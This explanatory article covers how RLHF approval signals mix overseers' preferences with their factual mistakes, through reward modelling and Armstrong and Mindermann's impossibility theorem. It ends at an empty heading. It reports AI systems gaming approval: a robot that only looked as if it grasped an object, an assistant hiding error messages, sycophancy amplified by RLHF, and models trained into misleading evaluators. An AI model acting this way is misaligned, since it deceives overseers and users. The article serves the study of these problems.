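# Separating an overseer's factual mistakes from their preferences in approval signals

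## Why an approval can mislead a system that learns from it

Developers train many AI systems, including chatbots, on human approval. A person, the *overseer*, judges something the system has done by rating it, choosing between two answers, or accepting or vetoing it. Training then changes the system so that it earns more favourable verdicts. Each verdict, or *approval signal*, depends both on what the overseer wants and on their beliefs, which may be false, about what the system did. Whether a system can separate the overseer's preferences from their mistakes, and follow only the preferences, is an open question in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend.

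In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind taught simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which clip came closer to the goal. One robot had to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) reports that this robot learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) adds that the evaluators sometimes approved because they believed the robot was holding the object.

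That approval is consistent with three different preferences. The evaluators may like hands that hover in front of balls. They may like grasped balls and have thought they were looking at one. Or they may want footage that looks like a grasp, which would be enough for an animator. Anyone who knows the task would pick the second explanation, but that knowledge doesn't come from the approval itself, since the recorded click is the same in all three cases. OpenAI dealt with this particular problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth, rather than by trying to reinterpret the clicks.

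### Where a bad verdict comes from

A verdict that looks bad to an outsider may come from a false belief, a lapse of attention or reasoning, or a value the outsider dislikes. People's judgements of chatbot answers include examples of each.

Users can easily form false beliefs because chatbot errors tend to be plausible. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, fact-checked a sample of 50 conversations from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with people from 75 countries. They found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Twice, a user picked the option with the most mistakes. Some of the errors were invented book titles credited to real authors. If a user prefers an answer because it recommends just the right book, but the book does not exist, the user has made a *factual mistake*. This is a false belief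 about the answer or its effects that bears on the verdict and that someone could check against the world. The user's verdict should change once they learn that the book does not exist.

Other people have the information they need and still judge wrongly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists favoring longer answers, because they look more helpful, as a common error in preference data. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to search for information, found that when the chatbot's answer was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more did worse, and some seemed to agree with whatever it told them. An error that consistently leans in one direction is a *bias*. Biases and factual mistakes overlap, since a person who skims two answers and takes the longer one usually ends up with a false belief about which is better. They need different remedies, though,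 because correcting one verdict doesn't stop the person from skimming the next time.

Other verdicts contain no factual mistake to correct. Among the PRISM respondents who mentioned human-like chatbots, 57% wanted them and 33% did not. One asked for "a false compassion" while noting that AI has no feelings. This respondent has no fact wrong, though an outsider may find the request sad or creepy. The request is a *preference*, something the overseer wants rather than something they believe, and a system that "corrected" it would be overruling the person.

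Real cases are not always easy to classify. Another PRISM user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. The dismissal could come from a false belief about vaccines, poor reasoning about sources, or a distrust of official institutions that no evidence would change. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, a choice between two answers comes without a reason.

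### How approval becomes a training target

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method behind the robot experiments. Developers later applied it to language models under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A person sees two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give each clip a numerical score that fits the choices so far. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a high score, then adjusts the system to raise its scores from the reward model, and the process repeats with clips of the new behaviour. People took three to five seconds over the average pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about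 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of option A. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the person picks A about 73 times in 100. If the gap is 3, they pick A about 95 times in 100, and if it is 0, they pick each option half the time. Fitting the reward model applies the formula in reverse, so if people pick A 73% of the time, the inferred gap is about 1. Under this model, the other 27 choices are mistakes, which become rarer as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is, so they added a 10% chance that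 the person answers at random. With that change, even the easiest comparison goes the wrong way one time in 20.

Random slips alone would be little cause for worry. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result for an overseer who sees everything and errs only as the formula describes. Given unlimited comparisons, the value of every course of behaviour is *identifiable* from the overseer's choices, because each share of choices corresponds to exactly one gap in score. The values are fixed only up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. In practice, reward models also remain fairly accurate when many labels are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell only from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were random, and was still 75.7% when half were.

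Mistakes that lean one way are different, because more data does not correct them. Suppose a real grasp is worth 2 to the evaluators and a hovering hand is worth 0. Evaluators who could judge depth would choose the grasp about 88 times in 100, and the fitted gap would be close to 2. From the bad camera angle the two clips look alike, so the evaluators choose the grasp about half the time, and the fitted gap is 0. The observed share will typically be within five percentage points of one half after 100 comparisons and within half a point after 10,000, so the extra data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. If the hovering hand looks a little tidier on video and wins 60% of the comparisons, the reward model scores it about 0.4 *above* the real grasp, and training pushes the robot towards hovering.

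Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the general condition. Errors wash out when they are independent of one another and centred on what the person stably prefers. Errors that persistently lean in one direction survive the averaging, even if each rater errs independently of the rest. (Their own candidate for such an error, raters whose judgement shifts under distressing working conditions, is still a hypothesis, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.)

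### What happens when training pushes on the mistake

Averaging is only part of the problem, because the system then optimises whatever the reward model has learned. Lang, Foote and colleagues proved that when overseers see only part of what happens, standard RLHF selects for behaviour that *looks* best to them. One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the user assumes the installation worked when no errors appear, hiding them earns approval.

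The best-studied case in language models is *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse what a user already believes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed mathematically how raters' bias towards replies that agree with the user carries over into the fitted reward, even with unlimited data. They also tested publicly available reward models on prompts in which a user states a wrong answer, using 64 replies per prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then optimised against the reward model by having a language model write several replies and selecting the one that scored highest. Increasing the number of replies led to more agreement on the prompts where agreeing replies already scored higher, and less on the others.

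Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why a rater would favour the reply that agrees with the user. The rater may share the user's misconception, or may know better and still like the reply that feels more supportive. The comparison data look the same in both cases, even though the first is a factual mistake and the second is at least partly a matter of what the rater values.

This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company blamed several changes in combination, so it is unclear how much the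 clicks contributed. OpenAI had also relied on users' approval to evaluate the update before release. Users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers felt that something was off.

The evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead their paid evaluators is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training raised human approval of a model's programs by 14.3 percentage points, and of its answers to reading questions by 6.0 or 9.4 points depending on the reward model, while correctness barely changed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and published their objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the training software had cut the stories so short that about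 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was not given the story at all. When they fixed this in one of the set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their result casts serious doubt on the size of the original effect. It is also consistent with the robot hand example, because a judge who cannot see the facts can only reward plausibility, and much of the problem may go away when the judge can see them.

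### Learning from what people do

Approvals are one kind of behaviour from which a system might infer what someone wants. Inferring this from behaviour in general is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a *reward function*, a numerical score for each state or action, and looks for a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward function behind it. For example, a system might watch a driver and infer how much they care about speed, comfort and staying in lane. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, showed that even optimal behaviour fits a large set of reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Real drivers also make mistakes, so one who misses a turning may dislike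 the road or may not have seen the sign. Choosing between two clips is also behaviour, so approval signals present the same difficulty.

A developer could respond by giving up on inference and copying the overseer's verdicts as faithfully as possible. Christiano objects in the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads to "human mimicry and no farther". A perfect copy of the evaluators would approve of the hovering hand exactly as often as they did. Copying limits the system's judgement more than its skill. OpenAI reported superhuman play in some of its test environments from human feedback alone, since people can often recognise a good performance that they could not give. But when people misjudge a performance, the copy misjudges it too. To do better, a system needs some account of which verdicts were mistakes, and an error in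 that account can lead it to discard a verdict that reflected what the person really wanted.

There are four main views on whether anyone can supply such an account:

- Behaviour alone can never separate what people want from what they get wrong, a claim that rests on an impossibility theorem.
- A system can learn people's biases alongside their goals if its designers first state some assumptions about how the two relate, as Rohin Shah attempted in work that he discussed with Filan (2020) on the podcast AXRP.
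- Mistakes about facts are a tractable special case, because a system with a model of what the overseer believed can, as Lang and Forré propose, credit the approval to the behaviour the overseer thought they saw.
- There may be no fixed preference to recover, since people often make up their answers on the spot, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

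## The view that behaviour cannot separate preferences from irrationality

The most pessimistic of the four views is that behaviour can never show what a person wants, however much of it a system observes. Christiano argues for this with the *easy goal inference problem*. Suppose a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls the problem "easy" because real systems have neither advantage, but he thinks it is still wide open.

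For an overseer, the table would contain a verdict on every possible output in every possible circumstance. In the case of the robot hand, it would show that the evaluators approve of the hovering hand from the bad camera angle but would reject it if they saw the same scene from the side. It would also show any changes in their verdict after a sleepless night or a moving speech in favour of hovering hands. The table only lists what the evaluators would do in each case, so someone has to decide that a second camera improves their judgement and a sleepless night spoils it. Without that decision, the table does not establish that the evaluators wanted a grasp and the camera fooled them.

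To judge better than its overseers, a system therefore needs a model of their errors. Christiano calls this model "the main affair" because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour the system keeps and which it discards.

An engineer cannot choose a model of the evaluators by predictive accuracy alone. Suppose that in one model, the evaluators want the robot to grasp the ball but misjudge depth when they have a single camera. In another, they want footage that looks like a grasp from wherever they are watching. Both models predict that they will approve of the hovering hand when they see it from the front, reject it when they see it from the side, and approve of a real grasp from any angle. But a system built on the first model would learn to grasp the ball, while one built on the second would learn to make the footage look like a grasp.

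The error models in use are mostly simple, like the random slips in the Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano doubts that a realistic one would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Human decisions come from a complicated mix of evolved processes, and the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not the answer people were looking for. He makes an exception for narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doesn't expect this to hold for designing a city or running a company.

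### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Christiano's essay leaves open whether the problem is hard or impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave it a mathematical form with three parts:

- The policy π gives the person's action in every state. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so π is Christiano's table.
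- The reward function R gives each action in each state a score between −1 and 1.
- The planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs.

A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with wants R and way of choosing p would do exactly what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so there is nothing more to learn by watching. The observer still has to pick the right pair out of all the compatible ones.

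Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. The theorem also establishes that if a planner can produce a policy, some reward function will make it do so. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. The planner p describes a person whose wants have no influence on what they do, which is implausible as psychology, but no observation of the person's behaviour could refute it.

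Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine rewards, even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, doubling every reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that one expert's behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a term that depends on the state, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a related ambiguity in comparison labels. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the older kinds of ambiguity are either harmless or disappear once the observer has seen optimal behaviour in enough different environments. The ambiguity created by irrationality can remain however many environments the observer sees.

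The proof of Theorem 1 uses a strange planner, but much more ordinary ones cause the same trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann build three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

- *The indifferent planner with zero reward.* The person wants nothing and simply follows π.
- *The greedy planner with a reward for doing what was done.* The reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate score, so it always picks the action in π. On this account the person is perfectly rational and wanted every single thing they did.
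- *The negation of the greedy pair.* All the scores change sign, and the planner picks the lowest score instead of the highest. The person always does what they want least.

Any pair has a negation that fits equally well. Define −p as the planner that flips the sign of every score and then plans as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Feed it the flipped reward function −R, and the two flips cancel:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

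Even a completely correct account of what a person wants and where they go wrong would fit their behaviour no better than an account with the opposite wants.

### An overseer who approves a false answer

Suppose a chatbot confidently gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening. The overseer approves the answer, but would reject it after checking the bridge's records. Their policy is therefore to approve the answer if they haven't checked the records and to reject it if they have.

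The sensible explanation is that the overseer wants false answers rejected but believes this one is true until they check it. R is +1 for rejecting the answer and −1 for approving it, whether or not the overseer has checked it. The planner picks the verdict with the lower reward before the check and the one with the higher reward after it. The table below compares this explanation with its rivals. The last two columns show the verdicts a system would record if it took over the judging and perfectly maximised each reward function.

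| Explanation | What the overseer wants | How they choose | Best verdict, unchecked | Best verdict, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | False answers rejected | Wrongly until they check | Reject | Reject |
| Negation of the sensible one | False answers approved | Rightly until the records confuse them | Approve | Approve |
| Greedy | To approve this answer unchecked and reject it checked | Rationally | Approve | Reject |
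| Negation of the greedy one | To reject this answer unchecked and approve it checked | Always against their own wishes | Reject | Approve |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By habit | Either | Either |

All five explanations fit the overseer's behaviour perfectly, and together they lead to every possible combination of verdicts. Most of the rival explanations are implausible. The greedy one is less so, since there may well be people who enjoy a confident answer and mind only when somebody shows them it was wrong.

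Armstrong and Mindermann use *regret* to measure the loss from choosing the wrong explanation. Regret is the value of the best possible policy under a reward function minus the value of the policy the system follows. They adopt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

The factor of one half comes from flipping the sign of a reward function. Of the possible reward functions, one has the widest gap in value, M, between its best and worst policies. The system's regret under that function is x, the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one. Flipping the sign of every score makes the worst policy the best, so the same system has a regret of M − x. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. By Theorem 1, the person's behaviour is compatible with both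 reward functions, so the system can't rule out the one with the larger regret.

In the bridge example, the best policy scores 2 in total over the two states and the worst scores −2, so M is 4. A system that copies the overseer's verdicts has a regret of 2 under both the sensible reward function and its negation. A system that always rejects the false answer has a regret of 0 under the sensible reward function and 4 under its negation.

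This is a worst case that gives every reward function equal consideration. A system that assigned the negated explanation a probability a million times lower than the sensible one would reject the false answer both times, with an expected loss of almost zero. But it is hard to say where the system would get those odds.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that preferring simple explanations, as scientists do, doesn't solve this problem, even though the silly explanations seem contrived. That would make Theorem 1 unusual among No Free Lunch theorems, which show that nothing can be learned without assumptions. Most of them stop being a worry once simpler hypotheses get more weight.

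They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every compatible pair contains the policy. Given a program for the pair, a few more instructions will apply p to R and produce π. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. Given a program for the policy, a few more instructions will build any of the degenerate pairs.
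3. So the degenerate pairs are within a few instructions of the shortest compatible pair, whatever that is.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the shortest program for the overseer's policy is a million bits long and each extra step adds 100 bits. Then no compatible pair is shorter than 999,900 bits, and no degenerate pair is longer than 1,000,300. This illustrates Proposition 7. Proposition 8 similarly shows that the negated pair (−p, −R) is about as complex as (p, R), because flipping two signs takes only a few instructions.

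The number of instructions something takes depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and everything else is very long. To exclude such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann list the operations their proof needs, such as applying a planner to a reward function, flipping both signs, or finding the action with the highest score. They call a language *c-reasonable* if turning any pair into its negation or into a degenerate pair never adds more than c to its length. A "reasonable" language is one where c is intuitively small. This restriction seems fair, because finding the highest score takes only a short loop in any ordinary language, while the designer of the language with the special 0 would have built the answer into it.

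Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't count against the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising complexity only in the reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is the simplest possible, and penalising it only in the planner favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them. In a note on Armstrong's informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to *regularisation*, the penalties on complicated models that machine learning engineers use. He still takes the proof as a hint that regularisation would fail too.

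### The part that is still a conjecture

Propositions 7 and 8 are proved, but they don't show that a preference for simplicity would reject the sensible pair. They show that the rivals are within c of the shortest pair in length, and the shortest pair could be the sensible one. Even a small difference in length might be enough to favour it. Under the standard weighting, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so if flipping the signs adds 20 bits, the negation starts out about a million times less likely than the original.

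Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, their Conjecture 9, that the sensible pair is not close to the minimum. They offer three arguments for it.

The first argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called *anchoring*. The sensible pair has to specify how strong anchoring is, who is most prone to it, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second argument is that people disagree about what is irrational. American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Singling out one pair would therefore take information that the policy doesn't contain. Finally, people have looked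 for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

None of this is decisive. The sensible pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, because the policy is also very complicated. Similarly, the laws of nature and the starting state of the universe contain more information than a list of everything that ever happens, since they also determine what would have happened if things had been different. They may still be the shortest way to generate the list. Physics also has degenerate theories, such as one with no laws and a complete list of events, and the search for the right theory has also taken a very long time, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

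Armstrong later restated the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021). He argued that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else. But the laws of nature also contain more information than the list of events, so this version still relies on something like Conjecture 9.

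If the brain contained something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might well include both, just as the shortest program for the motions of the planets includes gravity. If the brain is the tangle that Christiano describes, the shortest program would probably not represent wants or mistakes, and adding them would make it longer. The tangle seems more likely, which makes Conjecture 9 plausible, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

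### What people assume about each other

The theorems apply to people as much as to machines, yet people work out what others want all the time and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning premises that observing behaviour cannot supply. They see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that claims about what ought to be do not follow from claims about what is.

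Anchoring illustrates these assumptions. *Three anchorings* points out that almost everyone calls it a bias when a random number changes the price someone offers for chocolate, and nobody argues that people value naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. If people instead offer less because the vendor is rude, an outside detail has again changed what they offer for the same chocolate. But according to the essay, people would disagree about whether this is a bias, since many would say that wanting polite service is a good preference.

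*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) develops the example into an auction. A bidder offers more for milk chocolate than for dark, and bids higher after hearing a higher number. Six combinations of bias and preference produce exactly these bids. In one, the bidder likes milk chocolate and is biased by anchoring. In another, the bidder is fully rational and enjoys naming numbers they have recently heard. In a third, the bidder prefers dark chocolate, but the pleasant sound of the word "sweet" inflates their bids for milk.

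Letting these bidders choose the number the auctioneer announces would not reliably tell them apart. A rational bidder who enjoys echoing numbers should pick a low one and save money, while a bidder who wants to avoid anchoring should pick the price they already had in mind. But if the bidder picks that price, a defender of full rationality can add a reward for doing exactly that. Armstrong argues that this sounds like cheating only to someone who already assumes that people want money, spend it fairly efficiently and don't have odd desires about numbers. He thinks those assumptions are true, but observing the bids alone does not establish them.

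If the bidder or an overseer is asked whether a choice was a mistake, the answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the system has to decide whether to believe it. Armstrong's *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* (2022) describes an alien who concludes that humans are sincere when they speak emotionally in public and merely polite when they speak calmly in private. Her evidence is that people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and go on obeying them, so their conduct matches the praise. If someone calmly explains to her in private that she has it backwards, she takes the explanation for politeness, so she politely agrees and ignores it.

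One commenter suggested that the alien find facts that people have a motive to lie about, and see whether their public or their private statements turn out to be true. The reply was that the psychologists who design such tests start with roughly the same understanding of people as everyone else. That reply is weaker for facts than for wants, because there are no records in which the alien could look up what people want. If she understands the language, she can look up when the bridge opened, whatever she thinks about human sincerity, and learn which statements about bridges to trust.

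### Looking inside the person

The theorems assume that the observer knows only the policy. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper describes a poker hand in which the player's behaviour is ambiguous, but observing how she decides would resolve the ambiguity.

Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his confidence that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching belief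 about Bob's cards.

The paper gives a short program for each Alice. The Alice who wants money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The Alice who wants Bob estimates her chance of winning from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing.

Similarly, an overseer who approves a confident false answer may want the truth and believe they are getting it, or may suspect that the answer is wrong and like it anyway. The approval was a factual mistake if it depends on their estimate of whether the answer is true, but it may reflect a preference if it depends on how reassuring the answer sounds.

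An obvious objection is that observers don't need to look inside Alice's head, because they could watch her play a hand in which she already knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work for a human Alice, but answer that people already make many normative assumptions when they interpret other people. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong extended this point to an Alice who isn't human.

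Reading the program works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and brains don't have variable names. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes between knowing an agent's behaviour, knowing its internal mechanism, and knowing the mechanism with its parts correctly labelled as "beliefs", "preferences" and so on. He argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring the mechanism from behaviour but a poor one for labelling its parts. The simplest labelling may reduce "beliefs" and "preferences" to conduits and call everything else the "action selector", which is the indifferent planner again. Correct labelling needs further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

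In his informal version of the argument, Armstrong describes a very simple agent that presses one button, and switches to another whenever an outsider presses a third. The outsider may be overriding what the agent wants, freeing it from a constraint, or changing which button gives it pleasure. Nothing in the agent's program favours any of these readings. The poker programs are easier to interpret because they contain something that looks like a forecast and something that looks like a goal. *Anchoring vs Taste* also uses internal structure to distinguish two agents that behave identically. Anchoring is a bias in one and a preference in the other because information takes a different route through each.

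Some commenters on the alien essay thought this went too far. One argued that people know their own preferences, so the information must be somewhere in their brains. The reply was that preferences are an interpretation of a system, and that no easy interpretation stands out from the brain states alone. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* likens this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people predict things by treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. The commenter eventually accepted a narrower version of the point, that a method for inferring preferences from a brain would still have to specify which brain activity counts as having them.

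### How much has to be added

The theorems show that a system needs some normative assumption, but not how large that assumption has to be. Much of the later argument is about its size.

One reader of Armstrong's informal version thought a few obvious constraints would solve the problem. The reader had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich that morning, and said that any account on which they would rather have stabbed themselves could be rejected. They argued that enough examples like this would rule out most of the dangerous reward functions along with the useless ones. Armstrong replied that ruling out any one reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but that many of the remaining ones would still be simpler than the right one. Adding enough constraints to remove them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. When Armstrong asked for the exact constraints,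 the reader sketched a rule that scores pairs of planner and reward function, rewarding them for fitting good and bad examples of behaviour and penalising complexity. The reader admitted that they would patch the rule if Armstrong found a flaw.

Economists have long estimated people's preferences from their choices using assumptions about rationality. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, concludes that such models can predict behaviour in new situations accurately when the assumptions are at least roughly right. In one study, a model fitted to a control group predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change. This counts against some of the degenerate pairs in practice, because real observers never have the whole table and the indifferent planner doesn't help predict the missing entries. But if a pair predicts well, its negation does too, so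 predictive success can't show whether a system should pursue the inferred goal or its opposite.

Assuming full rationality doesn't remove all the doubt either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The paper assumes that the AI's goal is known, that it chooses optimally, and that it correctly predicts the effects of both treatments in the setting where people have observed it. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. Two internal models fit everything observed and favour opposite treatments, so the doubt comes from the AI's beliefs rather than its goal. The observations limit the AI's preference for one treatment over the other to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. That range includes zero, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will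 choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". They hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will let a system infer the rest. By 2021 Armstrong had suggested one such assumption. If an AI already understood human concepts, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to take this as roughly true. Language models make the idea more plausible, since they learn from a vast amount of writing in which people say who was fooled, who knew better and who regretted what. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this writing is still only behaviour, and trusting it is a normative assumption, but a developer could adopt that assumption without first cataloguing every human bias. When a commenter asked whether the psychology collection would really produce the right assumptions, the reply was that it wouldn't, though it would probably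 come much closer than other approaches and might be refined until it worked.

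## The view that biases can be modelled under stated assumptions

The impossibility theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people's wants lead to their behaviour. Many researchers who try to infer preferences accept the theorem but don't find it very discouraging, because observers usually know something about this link. They know, for example, that people give in to temptation, underestimate how long their work will take, and walk to restaurants that turn out to be closed. A designer can write down such tendencies as assumptions, let a system infer the rest from data, and then check how good the answers are.

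Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A system that treats all errors as random can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish later and overestimated it. A system that assumes people tend to underestimate their work can infer that the student wanted to finish earlier.

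Several of these methods use Bayes' rule. The designer lists candidate explanations of a person's behaviour, each combining some wants with a way of choosing, and gives each one a starting probability. The system then updates the probabilities as it observes the person:

P(explanation, given the behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour, given the explanation) × P(explanation).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well an explanation predicts the behaviour, and the theorem shows that absurd explanations can predict it perfectly. The second term is the explanation's starting probability. If the designer makes the modest normative assumption that this probability is zero for the explanation that people always do what they want least, no amount of data will raise it.

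### A walk past the donut store

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and weakness for temptation together. It was meant for people such as a smoker who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking.

The program represents temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

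In Evans and colleagues' main example, Alice is walking to lunch. She can eat at a vegetarian café or a donut store, and each meal has one value when she arrives and another a step later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, for a total of 2, while the café is worth 4 and then 8, for a total of 12. Let k be 1. The shortest route to the café goes past the donut store.

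| Where Alice is | Value of the donuts | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the donuts and 5 from the café | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 | 4/6 + 8/7 = 1.8 |
| At the donut store's door, 2 steps from the café | 10/1 − 8/2 = 6.0 | 4/3 + 8/4 = 3.3 |

Alice sets off for the café and ends up eating donuts, even though the café is worth six times as much to her in total. If she had just wanted donuts, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same chain. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind at the door. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*. She knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store.

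The program calculates how likely each candidate person would have been to take the observed route. Each candidate has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a level of impatience, a level of random noise, and a type (naive, sophisticated or neither). The program infers from Alice's route that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

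Now suppose there is a closed noodle shop on Beth's longer route. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The more confident she was that it was open, the better a taste for noodles explains her route. If she thought it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes noodles. The program treats a factual mistake and a bias as competing explanations of the same route, and assigns each a probability.

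In another example, a person eats at the donut chain twice and at the café once. The program assigns a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café, because they took the same long route to it as Beth. A version of the program that doesn't model temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues tested the program against human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought the person preferred the café, close to the program's 0.59. Another 71 people explained Alice's or Beth's route in their own words, without knowing whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's top three, and false beliefs and simple preferences both ranked above temptation.

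The walkers were fictional, so they had no true preferences to check against. The experiments show that the program's normative assumptions roughly match people's, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann thought an observer needed. This doesn't show that people's assumptions are right, and Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human judgement.

### Mistaken goals and plans

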